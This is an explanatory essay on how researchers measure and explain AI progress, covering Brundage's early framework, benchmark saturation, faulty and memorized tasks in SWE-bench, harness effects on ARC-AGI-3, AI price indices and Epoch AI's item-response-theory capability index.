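# Measuring and explaining AI progress in order to anticipate its social effects

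## What research on AI progress is, and where it began

Research on AI progress is the study of how the abilities of artificial intelligence (AI) systems change over time, including what progress consists of, how fast it is and what causes it. People in the field build tests, collect results over years, count the chips and researchers behind each advance, and try to work out where the trend leads. The aim is to help governments, firms and workers prepare better for the social effects of AI by giving them some idea of what is coming and when.

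The questions depend on one another. The rate of progress depends on what is measured. If a new model answers 90% of a test's questions correctly and the previous model answered 50%, the score has nearly doubled, but the errors have fallen to a fifth. On an easier test, where both models score 99%, there is no measured progress. A trend is also a poor guide to next year if its cause is unknown. If the improvement came from spending ten times as much on computers, for example, it will probably slow when the money runs short.

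Most public claims about AI depend on assumptions about its progress, which are usually unstated. Someone who says that AI will replace customer-service staff within five years is assuming that the job requires a particular ability, that AI is improving at it at a certain rate, and that the causes of this improvement will last. In *Modeling Progress in AI* (2015), Miles Brundage examined debates about technological unemployment and about an "intelligence explosion" (a runaway process in which AI systems improve AI systems). He found that the participants reasoned from different models of AI progress and rarely gave enough detail for anyone to check them.

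Arguments about safety also depend on the pace of AI progress. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the rate at which progress accelerates determines how quickly the risks from advanced models increase. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, in which acting too early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave the public exposed. How long a government can safely wait depends on how fast AI is advancing.

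People still disagree about what AI progress consists of. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that forecasts and charts built on benchmark results greatly overstate what AI can do in real research work. He grants that the systems are impressive but disputes which measurement counts. He is a commentator working mostly from figures released by OpenAI and Google, with little from Anthropic, so his case covers only part of the industry. Rejecting it still requires taking a position on what to measure.

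### How developers make and run a model

The leading systems use neural networks, which are made of many connected simple calculating units. Each connection has a strength, called a weight. Programmers don't write the network's rules by hand; during training, software feeds examples into the network, compares its output with the correct output, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error.

Bengio and colleagues describe two main stages of training. In pre-training, developers run the network over billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. In post-training, they refine the network with smaller sets of chosen examples or with reinforcement learning, in which a person or a program rewards good outputs, such as correct answers in mathematics, and penalises bad ones. Running the finished model is called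 inference. The weights normally stay fixed during inference, but the amount of calculation can vary. A "reasoning" system produces intermediate steps before its final answer, and more steps take more computing and often give a better answer. The same model can therefore get different scores depending on how much computing it uses.

A driver of AI progress is any input or other cause that contributes to it. Bengio and colleagues name three: compute, algorithms and data. Compute means both the chips and the calculations they perform. Researchers measure training compute, the calculation used to make a model, in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks the field, estimates that the largest known training run, for the model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

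Algorithms are the methods developers use, including the design of the network, the training procedure and techniques that reduce calculation. A better algorithm reaches the same performance with less compute. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, which OpenAI probably trained with less compute than GPT-4.5 but which does better on a range of tests. Data is what developers train models on, and both its quality and its quantity matter. All of these depend on researchers and money, which analysts often count as drivers too.

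A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare models. GPQA Diamond, for instance, consists of PhD-level science questions. A benchmark is saturated when the best models complete nearly every task correctly, so researchers can no longer use it to tell those models apart. If a model's training data contained the questions, a high score shows memory more than skill. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

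The frontier is the set of the most capable models at a given date, but usage varies. In Epoch AI's *AI Models*, a public database, a frontier model is one that ranked in the top ten by training compute when it was released. This definition would include a mediocre model trained with enough compute and exclude a very capable one trained with much less.

### What Brundage found missing

Brundage wrote his paper while at Arizona State University and published it through a workshop on AI, Ethics, and Society held in Phoenix in February 2016. The paper is short and does not fit a model to data. It argues for a research programme and sketches some parts of it.

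He complained that existing tests were static. Each test recorded what a system could do at one moment, and its designers mostly hoped to spur further work on that task. To predict anything about the future, a researcher needs a dynamic model that includes time or the effort people have spent. The researcher also needs to explain how results on different tests are related and what in society drives them.

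Forecasters did look ahead, but most of them had fixed on a single event. Brundage cites a count of at least nine surveys about future AI progress, and he observes that such predictions typically concerned the date of "human-level AI". He thought this a poor target. AI already far exceeded people in some areas, and a system can put people out of work while it falls well short of human level in general. Nor does a model of progress need dates to be useful. A plausible order in which tasks become easy to automate would help the public and policymakers even if nobody could say when. (He did draw lessons from the forecasting literature, among them that forecasts from models generally beat intuition.)

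Writers on AI risk came closer to what Brundage wanted. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had developed formulas relating the growth of a system's intelligence to the effort put into improving it and the difficulty of doing so. But such work often started with a system that already had human-level abilities in certain domains, which made it less suitable for anticipating economic effects. Technology roadmaps, many of them military, set milestones five, ten or fifteen years ahead and often seemed to rest on intuition. Brundage found nothing in this literature that fully modeled how hardware, algorithms and human effort combine.

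### Hardware, software and human effort

Many observers had already said that faster chips helped AI. Brundage wanted to know how, and he separated four links between hardware and software.

The most obvious cause of AI progress is faster hardware, which gives better results even with the same algorithm. Faster processors also let engineers train larger networks on larger datasets in a reasonable time, and larger networks solve harder problems. Brundage cites 2013 work by Katja Grace, who found that, in several domains, algorithmic progress had contributed about 50–100% as much to performance as hardware had. If those two were the only causes, hardware would account for between half and two-thirds of the improvement.

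Software also lets researchers use more hardware by splitting one job across many machines. Without such software, an extra thousand chips may add very little. His examples are DistBelief, which let engineers use large computing clusters for deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks), and Gorila, which did the same for deep reinforcement learning.

AI systems can also improve in speed. Either a more efficient algorithm or faster chips alone can complete a task sooner, with no change in the quality of the result. Brundage borrows this distinction between level and speed from research on human intelligence. The distinction matters in practice because a translation program that is no more accurate than before, but runs in a tenth of the time, may become worth using.

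The remaining link is indirect. Faster hardware lets researchers run more experiments, and a wider range of them, in a given time, so they find better algorithms sooner. An analyst who credits algorithms with half of the gain may therefore be counting some progress that came from hardware. The link could also limit an intelligence explosion. If finding better algorithms requires experiments, a company with thousands of automated researchers could still run short of chips to run them on. Brundage did not estimate how tight that limit would be, which is an empirical question, and he left the structure and parameters of the whole model for later work to test.

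Brundage soon applied his ideas to AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind. It had beaten Fan Hui, three times European champion at the board game Go, in all five of their formal games, and some commentators called this a sudden jump. In *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, written just before the program's match against Lee Sedol in March 2016, Brundage examined DeepMind's own figures. The smallest version ran on 48 ordinary processors (CPUs) and one graphics processor (GPU, a chip suited to many calculations at once), and the largest ran on 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs. The added hardware alone raised the program's Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, from around 2,200 to well over 3,000, which is the difference between an amateur and a professional. He estimated that the smallest version was only slightly stronger than the best earlier programs. DeepMind had also put 15–20 people on the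 project, while a rival effort at Facebook had one or two, and it had trained the program on a large collection of games from an online server.

Brundage still found the result impressive, but he held that nobody could infer major progress in algorithms from it without first adjusting for hardware, data and effort. His own adjustment was rough. The nearest rival program used a different mix of chips and had gone offline, so he could not make the equal-hardware comparison that would have settled the question.

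Brundage's scheme accounts for human effort in two ways. First, people produce the algorithms, so a model of progress needs some measure of research effort, such as years of work weighted by quality, or funding, which studies of clean energy had used. Second, an engineer can raise a system's score by spending months tuning it for one task, so the same score represents more progress if it was reached without the tuning. Brundage rated DeepMind's earlier DQN highly because it reached human-level play on a wide range of Atari video games without anyone adjusting its settings for each one.

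### The questions he left, and the work since

Brundage sorted the open questions into conceptual, empirical and normative ones. The conceptual questions concern what a model of AI progress should represent. One is whether research on human and animal intelligence can suggest which problems will be hard for machines. Another is whether near-term progress and a possible intelligence explosion need different models. A third is how progress in separate sub-fields, such as vision and language, leads to progress on systems that combine them. This last question has changed since 2015, because one general-purpose AI model may now process text, images and audio together.

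His empirical questions were how fast AI had progressed along each dimension, and how closely that pace had followed research effort, hardware and data availability. Answering them required quantifying what the literature had only described in words. He suggested using publication records and funding trends, and running surveys or experiments to find out which human and machine abilities consumers would pay for.

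The normative questions are about what to do with the answers. Should society speed up, slow down or otherwise adjust progress in some areas? What responsibilities do corporations, policymakers and consumers have? Should the field redefine its aims around systems that are provably aligned with human values, and if so, how would it measure success? These were topics for a workshop in 2015. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, discusses measurement in a world that is considering whether to slow frontier development.

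Much of the data and many of the tools needed to measure AI progress now exist. Eckersley and Nasser's *Measuring the Progress of AI Research*, an early database at the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, gathered benchmark results by sub-field and included a collection by Jack Clark and Brundage. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* is the ninth edition of a broad survey of data on AI, from research to public opinion. Epoch AI's database of models has more than 3,500 entries going back to 1950. When developers do not publish their training compute, Epoch AI estimates it if it can and labels the likely error. A "confident" estimate should be right to within a factor of 3, and a "speculative" one to within a factor of 30. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale. The newest data come from inside the companies, where most of the research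 happens. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says that outsiders' knowledge of automated AI research depends almost wholly on patchy, voluntary releases. Anthropic has since proposed regular measurements of how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents and how compute is allocated. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorts the company's internal data into the inputs, process and outputs of research. METR has reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff, although McCandlish concedes in a post in ETV Bharat that Anthropic redacted a lot of the published report.

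The work follows a rough order, because most steps depend on earlier ones. Researchers first choose what to measure. They then build a series, either by putting many benchmarks on one scale or by recording the length of the tasks that models can complete, fit a trend to it, and test whether the pace has changed. They also measure the inputs to AI progress, estimate how much compute and algorithms each contribute, and try to find out how much AI now speeds up AI research. They use all of this to make forecasts, and use the forecasts to estimate social effects. Governments and companies can then use both to act while they can still shape the technology. Errors in early steps carry over into later ones. If the best models already score near the maximum on the benchmark behind a series, the curve flattens, an analyst wrongly concludes that progress has slowed, and a ministry may shelve a retraining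 scheme that it will need two years later.

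## Choosing what to measure

A researcher charting AI progress must first decide whose performance to record. Brundage listed several candidates: one system tried on many tasks, a collection of specialised systems each tried on its own task, people and machines working together, and the ideas in the published literature. The choice can affect practical conclusions. Suppose one program converses well and another recognises damaged goods in photographs. Both abilities then exist, but a customer-service department that needs a single system to look at a customer's photo while talking to her may not be able to buy one. Plotting the best score on each benchmark has the same problem, since the top scores may belong to different models.

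Hardware matters too, because the same vision algorithm gives different results on a home computer and on the world's largest cluster. Brundage therefore preferred to speak of "states of the art", each with its conditions stated. Someone predicting what people will soon run on their laptops needs the home-computer result, even though it is lower.

Researchers also have to decide whether people may help the AI system. Brundage counted heavy human tuning against a result, but sometimes it matters how well people and AI perform together, and nobody can work that out from their separate scores. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments on people working with AI and reports that the pair often did worse than the better partner alone. Most of those experiments used much simpler systems than today's.

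An average score hides the bad runs. Margondai and colleagues describe Vending-Bench, a 2025 simulation in which a model manages a simple business over a long period. Every model had some runs in which it fell into a failure loop and never recovered, and a shopkeeper would care more about those than the average profit. Even a 1% failure rate would leave an insurer that receives 100,000 calls a month with 1,000 mishandled ones. People usually quote METR's time horizons (the length of task that a model can complete) at a 50% success rate, which few employers would accept.

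Progress can also be measured by the resources needed to get a result. *Accounting for the Neglected Dimensions of AI Progress* (Martínez-Plumed, Avin and colleagues, 2018) lists those that are usually left out when a score is reported: data, expert knowledge, human oversight, software, computing, hardware and development time. Under the paper's test, a system is an advance if it expands the Pareto surface, which is the set of best available trade-offs, so nobody has to decide how many dollars a percentage point is worth. If the best program scores 90% for $100 a run, a new one that scores 90% for $10 is an advance, although it breaks no record. A program that scores 92% for $5,000 is also an advance, but one that scores 89% for $200 is not.

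This test doesn't measure how large an advance is, and it only works if developers publish their costs, which they often don't. GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of professional tasks, led to a popular claim that models do such work about a hundred times faster and cheaper than experts. Margondai and colleagues point out that the claim counts only the cost of running the model and leaves out the time people spend specifying the task, checking the result and fitting it into the rest of their work.

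### How benchmarks fail

Saturation is the easiest failure to notice. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) tracks scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on subjects from history to genetics. The best model scored 43.9% when the test came out in 2020. GPT-4 later scored 86.4%, GPT-4o 88.7% in 2024 and GPT-4.1 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so no model can legitimately score much above 93%. When the leading models' scores are so close that the gaps could be noise, a test may be saturated.

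The usual remedy is a harder test. On Humanity's Last Exam, which shares a lead author with MMLU, the best score rose from 13.4% in early 2025 to 44.7% by April 2026. But there is no obvious way to convert points on one test into points on the other, so the new scores do not continue the old series.

Faulty tasks are harder to spot, because a score doesn't show whether an answer was wrong or wrongly marked. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of AI programming, has 500 problems from open-source software projects. The model gets a description of a bug and the code from before the bug was fixed, and writes its own fix. It passes if the fix passes hidden tests. When OpenAI released this version in 2024, it had paid for three engineers to review each problem. In the six months to early 2026, the top score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the test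 had reached a limit.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of the 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests were too narrow and would fail a correct repair that was not written in one particular way. For example, one problem's tests import a function called get_annotation, which the description never mentions, so a programmer who chose another name would fail. In 18.8%, the tests were too wide. For example, one description covers a single bug in a mathematics library, but the tests also check the repairs of two other bugs.

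The 59.4% covers only the problems that a strong model had trouble with, and it comes to about 82 of the full 500, or 16%. If those 82 were impossible, a model that solved everything else would score about 84%. The top score of 80.9% was already near that limit, so the slow rise in scores over those six months is poor evidence that the models were improving more slowly.

Some models had also been trained on the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 of the problems that OpenAI considered nearly impossible. One of them required a setting that the description never mentioned, and the model's written reasoning showed that it recalled the setting from the software's release notes. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt three models from different companies about every problem, for up to 15 turns each, to test what they had memorized. All three could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description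 for some problems. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given only its ID number.

Questioning a model can reveal leaks. Margondai and colleagues cite a study in which models read a bug report and guessed which file contained the bug. They guessed right far more often for projects that SWE-bench uses than for other projects, which suggests memorization. Statistics can help when nobody has access to the models. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, looked for benchmarks on which newer models did better or worse than their general ability predicted. On six of the nine benchmarks Zhu could test this way, performance relative to general ability varied with a model's release year. Leaked questions would produce this pattern, but so could other differences between models from different years.

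OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, then audited the replacement too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents examined those in detail, with a researcher making the final judgment, and marked 200 as broken. Separately, engineers reviewed the same 286 tasks, five engineers to each task, and marked 249 as broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of tasks overall were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

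Faults in SWE-Bench Pro can raise or lower a model's score, so adding a fixed amount for faulty tasks can't correct it. Strict tests and vague descriptions cause good work to fail, but some tests check so little that an incomplete repair passes. The best models' scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, 70% are sound, so a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones.

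OpenAI has a stake here, because it sells models that these benchmarks rank. Still, its findings reflected badly on its own model and recommendation, and Epoch AI has come to a similar view. Epoch AI once described the error rate of SWE-bench Verified as relatively low, but now labels its *SWE-bench Verified* "Flawed".

A benchmark can be hard, secret and free of errors and still measure the wrong thing. Psychologists say such a test lacks construct validity, meaning that it doesn't measure the ability people think it measures. METR (2026) examined the construct validity of SWE-bench Verified by paying four people who maintain its software projects to review AI-written fixes that had passed the automatic tests. The maintainers would have rejected many of them. The review covered only three of the twelve projects, but the models' pass rate on this sample matched their pass rate on the whole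 benchmark.

Epoch AI went further and gave models some of its own staff's work. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, none of six models, including the top two on its capability index, met its standard for an employee in November 2026. Work at one research institute is a narrow sample. But Lee argues that most benchmarks consist of well-defined, self-contained tasks that are easy to check, while people at work often have to find out what the task is.

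### One model, two scores

The software around a model during a test, known as the harness, provides its tools and memory and sets its number of attempts. In September 2026, the harness made the difference between a strong result and a near-perfect one. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and the ARC Prize Foundation published the model's scores on ARC-AGI-3 the same day. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) describes the benchmark as a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, in which an AI agent has to work out the rules and the goal.

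ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. In the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes that it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. The higher-scoring run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* adds that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter even with reasoning switched off, which is 34 points above its best score in the Standard harness.

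OpenAI gave the 99.9% in its launch announcement. News reports, including TNW's, compared it with the 7.8% that the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored using the Standard harness. That comparison combines the effects of a better model and better software, and software alone can raise scores substantially. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which OpenAI published five weeks before the launch, kept the model the same and changed only how the harness handled its reasoning and long conversations.

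The comparable score for a trend is 62.7%, which is still an eightfold rise from 7.8%. The 99.9% score is a better measure of what Astra can do today with software that suits it. The Standard harness may hold back a model designed to keep its reasoning between steps. A researcher could build a second trend using each developer's best software, as long as the earlier models got the same treatment, but this trend would measure models and harnesses together.

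### Price as a second dimension

A record score is of limited use to a buyer if each answer costs a fortune. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task when its o3 model took an earlier ARC-AGI test, as Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, point out. They studied how prices changed between April 2024 and November 2025. Developers charge by the token, a fragment of text that a model reads or writes. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the price per token by the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark, which gave the cost of the whole test. They then fitted this equation:

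log(price) = a + b × logit(score) + c × time

The logit of a score *s* is ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)). It stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so a rise from 98% to 99% counts for more than one from 50% to 51%. The number *c* gives the yearly change in price for a fixed score. Gundlach and colleagues restricted the main analysis to models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. The price of a given score on science questions or competition mathematics fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year for these models. The estimate for SWE-bench Verified was similar but was based on 21 data points.

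Meanwhile the cost of running the newest, strongest models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. Developers use ever more computing to reach new abilities, even as last year's abilities get cheaper.

How much of AI progress comes from higher spending depends on the kind of work. Gundlach and colleagues fitted trends to test scores over time, with and without holding cost fixed. On GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, scores improved about half as fast at a fixed cost. The difference was much smaller for mathematics and programming. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found even less effect on the length of tasks that models can complete. That length doubled about every three months under every cost limit Redwood tried, although the method may favour cheap tasks. A fixed-budget figure for science questions therefore doesn't carry over to programming.

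Economists who want a single price for the whole market need an index that holds quality constant. The simplest kind is a matched-model index, which follows each model's price from month to month. Suppose a company charges $10 per million tokens for one model, then launches a far better one at the same price and keeps the old model's price unchanged. The index doesn't move, although $10 now buys much more.

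A hedonic index fixes this by estimating what quality is worth. Zhu built one from 21,024 posted prices. The first step was to give every model a capability score *θ*, estimated jointly from 4,605 benchmark results. Zhu then fitted

log(price) = α + β*θ* + δₜ

where β is the extra price that buyers pay for a more capable model and δₜ is the price level in month *t* at a fixed capability. The monthly changes in δₜ make up the index. They equal the change in the average log price minus β times the change in average capability. From January 2025 to July 2026 the average log price rose by 0.07 a year, and the gain in capability was worth 0.58 a year. The index therefore fell by 0.51 a year, or about 40%. The matched-model index fell by 7%.

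The 40% estimate has a wide 95% interval, from 10% to 59%. Half of the fall came in two months, February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the market, and there was no fall from January to July 2026. When Zhu removed the six benchmarks suspected of having leaked questions, the ranking of the models hardly changed, but under one method the rate dropped from 0.89 to 0.38. A price index depends on the distances between models, which can be wrong even when their order is right.

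A fall of 40% is also much smaller than the five- to tenfold fall that Gundlach and colleagues found. They tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score, while Zhu averaged the prices of all models on sale. That difference explains only part of the gap, because the price of even the cheapest capable models in Zhu's data fell by a factor of about 1.6 to 2.3 a year. The two studies also cover different periods, and Zhu measured the price per token, while Gundlach and colleagues measured the price per completed test.

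The price per token can fall while the cost of completing a task rises. For example, if a model costs $10 per million tokens and uses 2,000 tokens on a task, the task costs 2 cents. If its successor costs $5 per million tokens but reasons at length and uses 10,000 tokens, the same task costs 5 cents.

Zhu also tried to measure the price per task but could not establish whether it rose or fell. The token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which Zhu had to apply to all the earlier months, and Zhu has since withdrawn a per-task result reported in the first version of the paper. Epoch AI estimates that the lowest price of reaching a given level of AI performance falls by a factor of 13 a year. Zhu's data include only 14 of the 87 models behind that estimate, so they can't confirm or refute it. An employer comparing AI with wages needs the price per task, but nobody has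 yet measured it month by month across the market.

### Old models in new papers

Even a good measure misleads if researchers apply it to an old model and readers assume the result describes current AI. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) collected 18,574 academic papers from 2022 to early 2026 that evaluate language models. In 12,668 cases, it could compare the models tested with the best one publicly available at the time, using the Epoch Capabilities Index. The median paper was 10.45 points behind, more than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap between the models tested and the best available widened by about 4 points a year.

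The lag arises because publishing is slow, researchers often test a cheaper version when a stronger one is available, and many run the model without tools or reasoning. Readers usually can't tell how the model was run. Only 21.2% of the full papers on reasoning models state whether reasoning was on. About half of all the abstracts also draw conclusions about "AI" in general.

The headline number is probably too high. Only 18.4% of the full papers give the date of the test, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate most of the others. Among the 746 papers that give a date and test a model with a score on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points. If the estimated dates are too late, the audit compares some of the tested models with models released after the test. Authors who record dates may also choose their models more carefully. Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat any of the experiments,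 so a newer model might have failed the same tests.

### Matching a measure to a question

Suppose a health service wants to know whether AI could answer patients' calls at night within two years. Before relying on a published score, its staff should ask:

1. Does the score belong to one system that the service could buy, or to the best of several systems on separate skills?
2. Which model did the researchers test, when, and with what settings? If the paper doesn't give all of these, the result can't support a claim about current AI.
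3. What does a completed call cost, including the nurse who checks the difficult ones?
4. How bad are the worst calls, and how common? An average is no help if one missed heart attack would end the scheme.
5. Are the leading models still well apart, and well below the highest score that the faulty questions allow?
6. Has anyone outside the developer looked for leaked answers, and have experts read a sample of the passes as well as the failures?
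7. Did the older models in the trend run in the same harness as the new one? If not, the staff can use the latest score but should ignore the slope.
8. Would experienced night nurses accept the answers that the benchmark marks as correct? A small trial on the service's own past calls could settle this, and it would be worth more than another decimal place on a public test.

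## Putting many benchmarks on one scale

Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, which is too short to show a long trend. Each benchmark also covers a narrow range of ability. OpenAI's early models GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much better than GPT. Its later models o1 and o3 would both score almost perfectly on WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common sense, so neither benchmark could measure all the progress from GPT-2 to o3.

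Researchers can join short series if some models have taken more than one test. Suppose model A scores 90% on an old test and 20% on a new one, while model B takes only the new test and scores 60%. A's two scores show how much harder the new test is, and B does much better than A on that test. With hundreds of such overlaps, a computer can estimate the strength of every model and the difficulty of every test together.

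Examiners have the same problem when students take different exams. They solve it with item response theory, a statistical method that gives each student an ability and each question (or "item") a difficulty. It assumes the chance of a right answer depends on the gap between the two. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to AI, with models in place of students and benchmarks in place of questions. It uses whole benchmarks because developers often publish only an overall score.

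### Capability, difficulty and slope

The formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark is

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, in the same units. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. If C equals D, the expected score is 50%. The slope α sets how quickly the score rises as capability increases. It is low for a benchmark that mixes easy and hard tasks, and high for one whose tasks are all about equally hard, because models then go from failing nearly all the tasks to passing nearly all of them over a small range of capability.

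In the paper, GPT-5 has a capability C of 2.65 at its high reasoning setting. On a benchmark with slope α = 2 and difficulty D = 3.15, the gap C − D is −0.5. Multiplying the gap by the slope gives −1, and σ(−1) gives a score of about 27%. Ho and colleagues found that the capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year. At that rate, the best model would reach 3.20 after one year and score about 52% on this benchmark. It would score about 77% after two years and 91% after three.

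In this example, capability grows by the same amount every year, but the score rises by about 25 points in each of the first two years and by only 14 in the third, as the benchmark nears saturation.

### Fitting the model

Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from Epoch AI's collection, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Running every model on every benchmark would give 6,802 scores, so about four-fifths are missing. Epoch AI produced some of the scores itself, with a consistent setup. The rest came from outside sources, which often used different harnesses for different models. Ho and colleagues left out any model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, because a model links benchmarks together only if it has scores on several.

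The 179 capabilities, 38 difficulties and 38 slopes make 255 unknowns. The software starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, and predicts all the scores. It then adjusts the unknowns to minimize the squared errors, with a small penalty for extreme values. This takes a few seconds. The software isn't given release dates or training compute, so the method doesn't force newer models to come out ahead. Newer models still do, and the capability of the best models rises roughly in a straight line over time.

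The scores cannot determine all 255 numbers. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the gaps between them unchanged, so the predicted scores stay the same. They also stay the same if every capability and difficulty is doubled and every slope is halved. The scale therefore needs an origin and a unit. Ho and colleagues supplied both by fixing WinoGrande's difficulty at 0 and its slope at 1, which leaves 253 unknowns. One unit is then the gain in capability that would raise a model's expected score on WinoGrande from 50% to 73%. When they fixed a different benchmark instead, the estimates changed very little.

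### What an ECI point means

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies this method with more convenient numbers. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Those models are 0.84 units apart on the paper's scale, so one unit equals about 24 ECI points, and 0.55 units a year equals about 13 points a year.

The fitting method has changed since the paper. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a Bayesian version that produces a range of plausible values for each model, from which Epoch AI publishes the average and a 90% interval. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no interval because their values are fixed to define the scale, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to those two. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to get an ECI, because scores near 0% or 100% carry little information.

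Epoch AI illustrates the slope with two benchmarks of the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML tests machine-learning programming, and ARC-AGI consists of visual puzzles.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

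ARC-AGI separates models near 145 on the common scale more sharply than WeirdML does, but it saturates sooner. At 13 points a year, the best models would go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI in one year and on WeirdML in almost three.

Only differences between ECI values are meaningful, because the scale's zero is arbitrary. A model at 150 is not 15% more capable than one at 130. The scale also has no maximum. Epoch AI calls it linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150, but this depends on the assumption that benchmark scores rise with capability along an S-shaped curve. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and it fitted the scores about as well. The two shapes imply different distances between models that score near the top or bottom of a test.

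The distances can also conflict with people's impressions. When Ho and colleagues included older data, GPT-4 came out about 0.6 units above GPT-3, and GPT-5 about 1 unit above GPT-4, yet many users had found the step to GPT-5 less impressive. That step may have felt gradual because more notable models came out between GPT-4 and GPT-5 than between GPT-3 and GPT-4. The scale may also be wrong about GPT-3, since that estimate rests on few scores.

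An ECI value is easier to understand when it is converted back into test results. In an early table from Epoch AI, the first version of GPT-4 has an ECI of about 126. It solved 92% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but only 1% of a mock version of AIME, an American mathematics competition. GPT-5, at 150, solved 87% of the mock competition and 25% of FrontierMath. ECI can also be compared with METR's time horizons, which measure the length of task that a model can complete. When Epoch AI launched the index, a 5-point increase corresponded roughly to a doubling of that length, though this relationship may not last.

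The index reflects how difficult tasks are for AI models, as Epoch AI notes, and does not compare AI with people. A puzzle that most children can solve counts as hard if most models fail it.

### Does the scale predict anything else?

METR's tasks are not among the 38 benchmarks, so its time horizons offer an outside check. Ho and colleagues took the models that METR had measured and used about 60% of them to fit a line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon. They then predicted the time horizons of the other 40%. The predictions had an R² of 0.85, where R² is the share of the variation that a prediction accounts for. The fitted relationship was

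time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

This gives GPT-5 a time horizon of about three hours. It also implies that a doubling of the time horizon corresponds to about 0.19 units, or 4.5 ECI points, which is close to Epoch AI's rule of thumb.

An R² of 0.85 is weaker evidence than it looks because newer models do better on both measures, so release dates alone would also predict time horizons fairly well. The held-out group was also small, probably about ten models. The comparison with single benchmarks is stronger evidence. GPQA Diamond gave an R² of 0.75, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. SWE-bench Verified had a negative R², which means guessing the average every time would have worked better. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but on only about ten models in all.

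The growth rate doesn't depend much on any particular benchmark. Ho and colleagues refitted the model 100 times, each time removing a random selection of benchmarks. The median rate was 0.54 units a year, and 95% of the results lay between 0.43 and 0.64. The capability scale behind Zhu's price index also ranks models much as the ECI does, with a rank correlation of 0.93 across 504 models. Both scales use Epoch AI's collection of scores, though, so errors in the collection would affect both. A rank correlation also doesn't measure the distances between models' scores, which a trend line depends on.

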